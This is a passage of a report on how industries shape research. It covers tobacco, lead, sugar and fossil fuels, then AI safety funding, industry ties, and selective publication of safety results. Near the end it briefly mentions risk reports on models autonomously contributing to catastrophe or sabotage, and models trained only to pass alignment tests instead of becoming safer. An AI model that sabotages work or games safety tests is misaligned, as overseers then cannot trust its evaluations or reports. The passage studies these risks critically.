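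Some historians doubt that the committee was only a front. In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues assessed how it reviewed the published epidemiology between 1954 and 1964, and found the work "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased". This is stronger evidence that its staff took the literature seriously than that the public got a fair account, because sharing results selectively also requires knowing the literature.

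### Grants to scientists who disagreed with the industry

McAllister counted 1,335 grants from the council to about 1,200 scientists between 1954 and 1999. The council spent about $317 million, including contracts and conferences, and its funding led to at least 6,400 publications, most in peer-reviewed journals.

Few of these scientists seem to have shared the industry's public position. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed scientists with council grants for *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (1991) and found that the vast majority thought smoking was addictive and caused a wide range of serious diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reports that 93% strongly believed smoking caused most deaths from lung cancer. The industry replied that it sponsored research without regard to results.

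That reply may well be true of most grants, but it doesn't settle much. According to TobaccoTactics, much of the research concerned the basic biology of cancer rather than the harms of tobacco. A study of how cells divide can't embarrass a cigarette company, whatever it finds or its author believes about smoking. The tobacco companies seem to have selected scientists mostly by topic, whereas the company in Holman and Bruner's model selects them by method. This let the tobacco companies say that eminent scientists were still looking for the answer. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports critics' warning that the industry could use even fully independent researchers in this way.

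The council did pay for some direct tests of smoke. From about 1970 to 1981, it spent nearly $12 million on contracts with a commercial laboratory that exposed mice to smoke. It also paid Freddy Homburger's laboratory to expose hamsters to smoke, and ended that work in 1973. Homburger later said that council representatives had pressed him not to call the animals' growths cancer. If so, they went beyond choosing which honest work to fund and tried to change a finding.

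McAllister's totals also leave out the council's "special projects", in which the companies' lawyers were heavily involved. According to a 2006 court opinion quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, lawyers told scientists what research they "should and should not undertake", vetted papers, and often hid the industry's ties to the expert witnesses it paid. The grant programme could therefore have been as independent as McAllister says while the special projects, run for use in court, were not.

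### Hueper and asbestos

Wilhelm Hueper, who headed the environmental cancer section of the US National Cancer Institute, had warned for years, correctly, that asbestos caused cancer, but he thought smoking was at most a minor cause of lung cancer. When he prepared a talk questioning the link to tobacco, the committee promoted it with his permission. Shortform suggests that his work as a witness in asbestos lawsuits may have shaped his view, since asbestos companies had a reason to blame workers' illnesses on cigarettes. SourceWatch's *Wilhelm C Hueper* alleges secret ties to the tobacco industry in the 1970s, but it is a wiki, and ties that late would not explain his views twenty years earlier.

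O'Connor and Freeborn report that the tobacco companies also promoted research on many other causes of lung disease, including air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage. In the Nautilus interview, Weatherall says the industry paid for good research on mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, so that it could point to other environmental causes in court. Much of the science used for this industrial distraction was sound.

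Whether a rational reader should have been distracted is a separate question. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published lung cancer death rates for American insulation workers, who handled asbestos, and for a comparison group.

| Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people per year | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| No asbestos work | 11 | 123 |
| Asbestos work | 58 | 602 |

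Smoking multiplied the death rate by about 11 without asbestos and by about 10 with it. By O'Connor and Freeborn's rule, causes that multiply each other's effects in this way do not explain each other away. Without smoking, about 91% of the deaths among smokers in the comparison group would not have happened. Among the asbestos workers who smoked, the figure is 90%, so asbestos barely reduces smoking's share of the blame. (Asbestos was also necessary for about 80% of those workers' deaths. The shares add up to more than 100% because most of the deaths needed both causes.)

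A juror who assumed that the shares of deaths blamed on each cause had to add up to 100% would have made a serious mistake in the tobacco companies' favour. But nobody had these figures in the 1950s, and a reader could reasonably have thought that more deaths from asbestos meant fewer from tobacco.

### What the tobacco companies said and what they knew

Denying what one's own scientists have found is different from promoting genuine studies. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Kessler (2006), the federal judge who tried the government's case, concluded that the tobacco companies had carried out a scheme to defraud in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged. For decades they had falsely denied and minimized the harm of smoking while recognizing it in internal documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held them liable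 under a civil racketeering law, and an appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009.

It is harder to say when denial became dishonest. The government argued that scientists had a "categorical understanding" of the link by late 1953. A lawyer for the cigarette company Brown & Williamson replied that denying proof was still reasonable in the 1960s, and that the executives at the Plaza Hotel had not intended to defraud anyone. Kessler held that the evidence grew from 1953 onwards, but that there was no scientific consensus until the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. On that view, the claim of "no proof" was contestable in 1954 but indefensible in 1970. The companies' promise to disclose what they learned did not depend on a consensus, so whether they kept it can be judged from the start.

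Historians have testified on both sides of tobacco lawsuits, usually for a fee. History News Network counts at least 29 who testified for the industry, most often that everyone had always known cigarettes were dangerous and that experts could still responsibly disagree after 1964. Rosner (2009), in *Trials and Tribulations*, notes that a president of the American Association for the History of Medicine had worked on tobacco companies' cases for nearly fifteen years. Robert Proctor, who has testified against the industry, criticizes this testimony in *Everyone knew but no one had proof* (2006). David Rothman, a historian at Columbia University, argues that historians can serve as expert witnesses without giving up their integrity. Even if they can, lawyers choose which historians to call, and choosing a sincere historian with convenient views is a form of industrial selection.

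### Lead: one laboratory and a burden of proof

In the 1920s General Motors and Standard Oil began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made it died of lead poisoning, and the Surgeon General called a conference in 1925 on whether it was safe for the public. Robert Kehoe, a physician working for the manufacturers, told the conference that the industry would give up the additive if anyone could show it was dangerous, but not on the basis of opinion. Critics such as the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson thought the manufacturers should have to show it was safe.

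Kehoe's rule largely prevailed, and for the next forty years he produced most of the relevant evidence. He ran the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the additive's makers while serving as their medical director. In 1926 a government committee had asked for continuing independent studies. When the US Public Health Service let the industry add more lead to petrol in 1959, it expressed regret that those studies had never taken place.

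Kehoe could have reached his conclusion without inventing data. He found lead in everyone he tested, including villagers in Mexico who lived far from any traffic, and he concluded that it was a natural part of the body, harmless below a fairly high threshold. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes, so they were a poor standard for what was natural. In terms of the network models, Kehoe had a strong methodological bias and almost no colleagues with a different one. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulated company could keep a field from agreeing on the truth when it was the only funder, and lead research came close to having only one.

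The correction came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who worked outside the field. He had built an exceptionally clean laboratory to measure traces of lead in meteorites, which he used to work out the age of the Earth. The same care let him see how much of the lead in other laboratories' samples was contamination. In 1965 he argued that the typical American carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had shown that such levels were common, but Patterson argued that this did not make them natural or safe.

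Patterson's work undermined the baseline, but it didn't show that ordinary exposure hurt anyone. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, supplied much of the evidence of harm in 1979 by measuring lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning, yet those with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, and their teachers rated their behaviour as worse. Two psychologists who had worked for the defence in a lead pollution case later accused Needleman of scientific misconduct. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and other studies supported the main result. By then the United States was already phasing out leaded petrol, and Americans' average blood lead level was falling with it.

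Historians agree more about Kehoe's dominance than about whether the lead industry was honest. Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner's *Deceit and Denial* (2002) uses company papers to argue that lead manufacturers knew of dangers and hid them. Peter English's *Old Paint* (2001) argues that makers of lead paint acted reasonably given the medical knowledge of their time. In court cases, Markowitz and Rosner gave evidence against the lead companies, while English worked for them. Kehoe's laboratory doesn't fit neatly into either account. He probably believed his own conclusions. If so, the companies got forty years of reassurance mainly by funding one man's method and leaving others to prove harm without comparable money.

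### Sugar: a paid review and an unfinished study

Cristin Kearns, a dentist, found many of the sugar industry's papers in library collections. In 2016 Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published letters showing that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, had paid Harvard nutrition scientists $6,500 for a review of diet and heart disease. The foundation told them what it hoped for, suggested papers to address and saw drafts. The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 and did not mention the foundation's payment. It criticized studies that implicated sugar more harshly than those that implicated fat, and recommended changing the fat in people's diets.

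In 2018 the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer challenged this account in *Science*. They argued that the Harvard scientists were mainstream researchers who already thought fat was the main problem, and that journals at the time did not expect authors to disclose funding. One of the scientists, Mark Hegsted, later helped with the 1977 dietary goals for Americans, which advised people to eat less sugar. He would have been unlikely to do this if the industry had bought him. As O'Connor and Freeborn summarize the argument, there is little evidence that industry funding directly affected the nutrition research.

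Johns and Oppenheimer make a good case that the reviewers weren't corrupt, but a much weaker one that the funding had no influence. A trade body that wants a favourable review does best to hire respected scientists who already agree with it, so we would expect industrial selection to produce reviewers with these earlier views. To show that the money mattered, Kearns and colleagues would need evidence that without it the review would not have appeared or would have treated sugar differently. The letters about drafts suggest that the treatment of sugar would have differed, but they don't settle the question. Sugar money was also never the field's only source of bias, given what egg and dairy groups were spending.

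A more direct case is an unfinished experiment at the University of Birmingham, which Kearns, Dorie Apollonio and Glantz described in 2017. The foundation, by then under a new name, paid for research on rats fed sugar or starch. Early results suggested that sugar raised blood fats through its effect on gut bacteria, and that it might be linked to an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. The researcher asked for a few more weeks of funding to finish, the foundation refused, and the results never appeared. The foundation's successor, the Sugar Association, said that the study was late and over budget and that the foundation was restructuring. How much a reader should infer from the missing results depends on whether the foundation ended the funding for those reasons or because of the early findings.

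The sugar industry also helped to set a public agency's research agenda. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt) examines a US government programme against tooth decay that began in 1971. The agency included most of an industry submission in its first call for research proposals, and the programme focused on reducing the harm from sugar rather than on getting people to eat less of it. The agency had its own reasons for wanting industry's help, as did the National Cancer Institute, which invited tobacco companies around the same time to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette. The institute lacked the companies' expertise and expected that they would have to make the product.

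The two industries shared people as well as methods. The sugar foundation was set up in 1943 and the tobacco committee in 1954, the year it hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. He stayed for decades and was one of the colleagues who explained the council's work to McAllister in 1983. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that the sugar industry invented many of the methods usually credited to tobacco. Hockett could have brought these methods with him, but the tobacco companies also employed Hill & Knowlton, and both industries could have had the same idea independently.

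### Fossil fuels: good forecasts and doubtful advertisements

Exxon's scientists began studying climate change in the late 1970s. In *Science*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared the global warming projections that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the scoring method. On average, they predicted about 0.2°C of warming per decade, close to what happened, and they were about as accurate as independent researchers' projections.

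The company's public statements were very different. In 1997 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil conference in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. In a 2017 study of the company's communications, Supran and Oreskes found that, among those that took a position, about four-fifths of internal documents and research papers accepted human-caused warming, while about four-fifths of *New York Times* advertisements expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected to the comparison, and a critic pointed out that many of the advertisements came from Mobil, a separate company until 1999. Supran and Oreskes then analysed the two companies separately and concluded that each had misled the public.

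*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes Exxon as having chosen not to disclose its findings. This fits some of the early internal forecasts, but Exxon's scientists also published dozens of papers in scientific journals, so the company did not hide the subject from other scientists. As in the propagandist model, journal readers got a different picture from newspaper readers. Raymond's claim about cooling went beyond selective sharing because it contradicted his own company's research. Courts have treated this record differently from tobacco's. In 2019 a New York judge rejected the state's claim that ExxonMobil had misled investors about the costs of climate regulation, though that question was narrower than whether it had misled the public.

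The evidence on universities is less direct. Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp (2022), in *Nature Climate Change*, used software to rate the tone of more than a million sentences in about 1,700 reports, mostly from university energy centres. Centres with fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, whereas centres that relied less on such funding did not. Tone is a rough measure of bias, since a favourable sentence about gas can be correct. The money might have changed what the centres wrote, or the companies might have chosen centres that already favoured gas. Even in the second case, readers would see more reports in favour of gas than they would have otherwise.

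Later work has added more documents than measurements. In 2024, Democratic staff of two US congressional committees published subpoenaed company papers that describe university partnerships partly as a way to gain credibility and influence over policy. That year, Sofia Hiltner and colleagues searched about 14,000 articles on research funding, bias and conflicts of interest and found only seven that mentioned fossil fuels. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* adds that fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, which shifts attention from producers to consumers, much as Coca-Cola's research on exercise did.

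### Intent, effect and the missing archives

An internal memo is unusually strong evidence of what a company was trying to do, because its writers did not expect critics to read it and had little reason to make themselves look worse. It is weaker evidence that the plan worked. A public relations firm has an interest in telling its client that a campaign changed people's minds, so historians should discount that claim as they would a sponsored trial.

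The number of cigarettes smoked per American adult fell in 1953 and 1954, after the first reports on cancer, then rose again until 1963. The committee's campaign may have reassured smokers, but the rapid spread of heavily advertised filter cigarettes and smokers' addiction could also explain the recovery. No file can show how many people would have quit if the pamphlet had never gone out. Estimating that would require comparing otherwise similar people who did and did not receive the industry's material.

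Effects are easier to trace where a few officials made a decision and wrote down their reasons. In 1959 the Public Health Service said it regretted its lack of independent data on leaded petrol, so Kehoe's near-monopoly on such data probably affected that decision. Effects on public belief about smoking are harder to trace because that belief had far more causes and there is no such record of them.

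Historians are also limited to the archives they can get. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* notes that nothing like the tobacco papers exists for most corporate sectors. *The science of spin*, a study of the tactics companies use to create doubt, chose its five cases because they were already well documented, and avoided companies with ongoing lawsuits. This is a sensible way to study how the tactics work, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

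Suppose 10 out of 100 industries have misled the public about research, and internal papers become public for half of those 10 but only 5% of the other 90. Historians would then have about five archives from industries that misled the public and between four and five from industries that did not. More than half of the archives would show misconduct, although the true rate was one in ten. Archives can also understate the rate of misconduct. An industry that hid its conduct well would never enter the sample, and one that had learned from the tobacco cases might avoid putting its plans in writing or send them through lawyers, whose advice courts usually keep confidential.

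## Who funds and carries out AI safety research

AI safety research has no equivalent of the tobacco archives, so the evidence about who influences it comes mostly from funders' announcements and outsiders' counts of things like grants, staff, authors' employers and paper topics.

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment, which means getting a system to do what people intend. Frontier AI companies do a lot of this research. Outside the companies, philanthropists provide most of the funding for which figures are published. By contrast, companies sponsored all of the antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues examined.

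### Philanthropic money

The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It approved $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, nearly as much as its total for 2024. It also approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

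The table combines Coefficient's own figures with estimates for other large funders from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). (Manifund is a small funder itself.)

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
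| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

Many of these numbers are best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. With that double counting, the amounts for all 13 funders on Manifund's list add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient.

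Some of the listed funders now share a donor. Moskovitz, who also funds Coefficient, is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and is one of the first funders of Lightcone Commons. The research nonprofit FAR.AI named both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, along with Schmidt Sciences, among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

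The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify because it is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. It has more to give away when the company does well. Its AI programme also covers biological threats, cyberattacks and effects on young people, so safety research will get only part of the $250 million. Manifund found no published list of the programme's grants as of 1 November 2026.

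Some other funders try to avoid this kind of interest. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies, it donates the shares to a malaria charity by default. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

### Company and government money

The published figures for AI companies' funding of outsiders are much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. The fund distributed most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has named no grantees in 2026, and appears to be winding down. In 2026, Google DeepMind and four other funders offered a combined total of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems.

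OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. That is about a fifth of the £27 million total announced in the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, but the announcement doesn't give their amounts.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in as much as the Forum's whole fund in under an hour and a half, and as much as Coefficient's planned $1 billion in about five and a half days. A frontier AI company could become the main funder of outside safety research if it wanted to, although revenue is not spare cash.

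British, Canadian and Australian public bodies help fund the Alignment Project. It received more than 800 applications and made 60 grants after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final proposals. Its advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, according to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In it, the government also promised a second round that summer, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

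Two US government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run a programme called AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Such grants are only part of government spending on this research, because public institutes also pay for their own researchers and computers.

### Research inside the companies

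It is harder to find out how much safety research the companies do themselves. Olson (2026) suggested in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives the count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It adds that the column doesn't define a safety job. The percentage could change a lot depending on whether the definition covers content moderators as well as alignment researchers.

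*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of full-time technical safety researchers in the whole field, companies included, at about 604. Dividing 373 by 604 wouldn't reliably show whether four companies employ most of the field, because the counts have different dates and probably different definitions.

Publication counts are another imperfect measure. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With a language model's help, they classed 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability. They split credit for a paper when its authors came from several institutions. Counted this way, safety and reliability research made up 16% of the companies' papers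 and 12% of the universities'.

Safety's true share of the companies' research is probably lower than 16%, because they have commercial reasons to keep work on improving their models private and less reason to hide safety work that makes them look responsible.

The companies produced fewer than half as many generative AI papers as the universities, but their papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. So a company can influence outside researchers who build on its papers, even if it doesn't pay them.

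### Access, computing power and jobs

Companies also have information that researchers need and can't easily buy. Strauss and colleagues list records of how people use a model, reports of safety failures, the data used to adjust the model's behaviour, and internal test results. Outsiders have to rely on incidents reported in the press, a few released collections of conversations, and their own tests of public models. University partnerships can offer more access, but companies typically limit it tightly and require their approval for publication.

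*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. In reality, anyone could check Exxon's forecasts against public temperature records, but nobody outside an AI company can check a claim about its users in the same way.

The comparison fits less well for research on the models themselves. A researcher can ask a public model thousands of questions, or download an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters are public) and experiment on it directly. The dependence is greatest for research on unreleased models and on how a model affects people who use it for months.

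Access to models and computing power can therefore be as valuable as a grant. The UK AI Security Institute advertises priority access to top models when it recruits staff, and its Alignment Project can offer researchers cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the whole Alignment Project, although computing power probably costs NVIDIA less than it would a university.

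Jobs also create ties to AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's technical staff includes senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays $2,100 a week and leads to a full-time job for over 40% of fellows, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. This source is weak, since it puts Coefficient's AI safety spending for 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of Coefficient's own figure. A young researcher who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, but a funding statement would not mention that incentive.

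### Counting industry ties

Researchers worried about these ties before the current boom. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 study in which Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' role in universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science academics they examined had at some point received money from a large technology company or worked for one. This measure is very broad, since a student prize or a summer job decades ago would count.

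Casper and colleagues also examined a 2024 article that called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president, had company affiliations that the article did not list. A note was later added that some affiliations were missing, but it did not list them.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, counted company ties in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from company authors, so most of the papers with company ties were collaborations. The count leaves out ties that consist only of funding, such as a professor's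 company grant. Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but stress that having a conflict does not mean acting on it.

The most detailed study of such ties is *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), in which Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, written by 1,210 authors. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

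They found such a tie for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of papers showed any sign of one in print. Even among the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of authors had a tie, but the share of papers is higher because one tied author is enough to count a paper. If ties were spread at random, a paper with three authors would have about a 50% chance of including a tied author.

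A small group of authors had most of the ties to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues added up the years in which each author had funding from or collaborated with each company, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. A year with a small grant counts the same as a year with a large one, so the total doesn't measure how much money authors received.

The true share of tied papers could be higher than 49%. When the team checked the CVs of academics who edited the papers, only 14% of their company-funded years had appeared in the public data. However, the most common tie was collaboration, which is often less concerning than a salary. The team's own declaration shows how hard ties are to avoid. One member was named on a Meta grant but received none of the money, and two belong to a research centre that has had funding from Microsoft.

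Ties also varied by topic. They were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms caused by the platforms themselves. This pattern is consistent with industrial distraction, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported people who already had them. The research on platforms also used more terms from network theory, and theorists may need less help from companies.

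### From social media to AI safety

These percentages can't be applied to AI safety, because the study included no AI safety research. In both fields, companies control important data, employ many of the experts and could face regulation because of the findings. But the fields also differ greatly. Philanthropists pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies, and researchers can experiment on AI models far more freely than on a social network.

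None of the studies described here measures how many AI safety papers have company ties, how many of those ties the authors disclose, or whether a few researchers receive most of the support. Company ties would be harder to count than in social media research because many safety papers appear on company websites, where journals' disclosure rules don't apply. The main database that Strauss and colleagues used also contained nothing from Anthropic. Bosten and Kleinberg note that the main association for language-processing research doesn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

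Counting ties would still not show whether they affect results. For drugs, Lundh and colleagues compared the conclusions of sponsored and independent studies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not compare findings, and this report has no equivalent comparison for AI safety.

A company can look impartial in each study while applying a stricter standard to harms than to benefits. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a joint study by Meta and outside academics in which leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but correcting for the many outcomes tested raised it to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction was good practice, but earlier Meta research on the benefits of its products had accepted any p-value below 0.1.

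### Which safety topics the companies study

In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the companies' safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities had far more influence in research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses of AI. About 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The researchers conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks. The next table breaks the figures down by area, with each area's share of the group's papers in brackets.

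| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

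Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. Without them, the companies' share would be slightly higher than the universities', about 3.5% against 3.2%. Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, so the difference in medicine may well reflect expertise and access to patients. The difference in misinformation is harder to explain that way, because the companies can see how people use their models to produce it. They also have an obvious reason not to publicize the problem. But that comparison rests on only eight company papers, and a keyword search will miss papers that use other words.

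The stronger finding is that both groups paid little attention to these areas. None of the papers on persuasion and related behaviour covered addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots, although families have sued the chatbot company Character.AI over alleged harm to teenagers. The data stop in March 2025, so later work may have begun to address these areas.

The focus on alignment may also have several causes. Companies can profit from alignment because it makes their products more useful. They are well placed to study it because only they can alter their largest models. Strauss and colleagues add a third cause, a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic outcomes, which they think spread through the companies and then into universities.

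Major philanthropists share that concern. Coefficient's 2026 call for new AI safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher who wants to study chatbot addiction would have to seek funding elsewhere, perhaps from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns part of the chatbot company OpenAI and lists AI's impact on young people among its priorities.

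## What AI companies publish and withhold about safety

Frontier AI companies test their own models for safety and choose which results to publish. A company that published only the reassuring results would be practising biased production, and nobody could tell from the published tests alone. Technology companies have withheld some unfavourable findings but voluntarily disclosed others.

### How results reach the public

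Researchers at AI companies usually need their employer's approval to publish papers. When a company releases a model, it often issues a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which argues for its assessment of the overall risk from its models, including some it hasn't released. Outside evaluators publish reports too, and employees sometimes leak documents.

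| Channel | Who decides what appears | What an outsider can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The company | Projects that nobody wrote up |
| System card | The company | Tests left out, and how often staff repeated the others |
| Risk report | The company | Redacted evidence, and evidence that staff never collected |
| Evaluator's report | The evaluator, on terms agreed with the company | Whatever the company redacts or never shows the evaluator |
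| Leak | An employee or former employee | Documents that the leaker didn't have or didn't choose |

Risk reports are the newest of these. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic released the pilot with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. By August 2026 the format had grown into a long, structured argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), lists limitations, and includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, the company's own model.

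Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to pass the tests. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Because companies choose their evaluators, a sincere evaluator with lenient methods could get more of the work, which would be a form of industrial selection.

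### How many tests a company ran

The number of tests a company ran matters most and is usually missing from what it publishes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and a company tries 20 slightly different versions of a safety test, with ten runs each. Each version has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of showing no misbehaviour, so about seven of the 20 will show none. The company could publish one of those seven and accurately report no misbehaviour in ten runs, although it had seen about 20 failures in 200 runs.

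The best-documented case of this kind concerns popularity instead of safety. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models there and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

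The site's operators replied that any developer could test before release, that they had openly described the policy, and that choosing the version people like best is a legitimate use of testing. That is a fair point if the versions really differ and the company releases the winner, because new votes will then correct a lucky score. With Llama 4, however, the version that Meta advertised as ranking near the top was not the one it let people download. Meta had labelled it experimental, and the operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. (Many of the researchers behind the study worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticized.)

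Social media companies' research on their own remedies has the same problem. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* discusses a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Facebook banned them during a 2020 surge in hate speech that later subsided on every platform, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. The company had presumably tried other remedies over the years, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who wrote the critique, knew of no published study of one that failed. Readers therefore can't tell whether Facebook tried other remedies that failed before it reported this success.

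### What METR saw in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material the public doesn't have, so its reviews give some idea of what readers are missing.

Some problems were visible in the public version. METR (2026) examined the part of the February 2026 report about the risk of Claude automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field.

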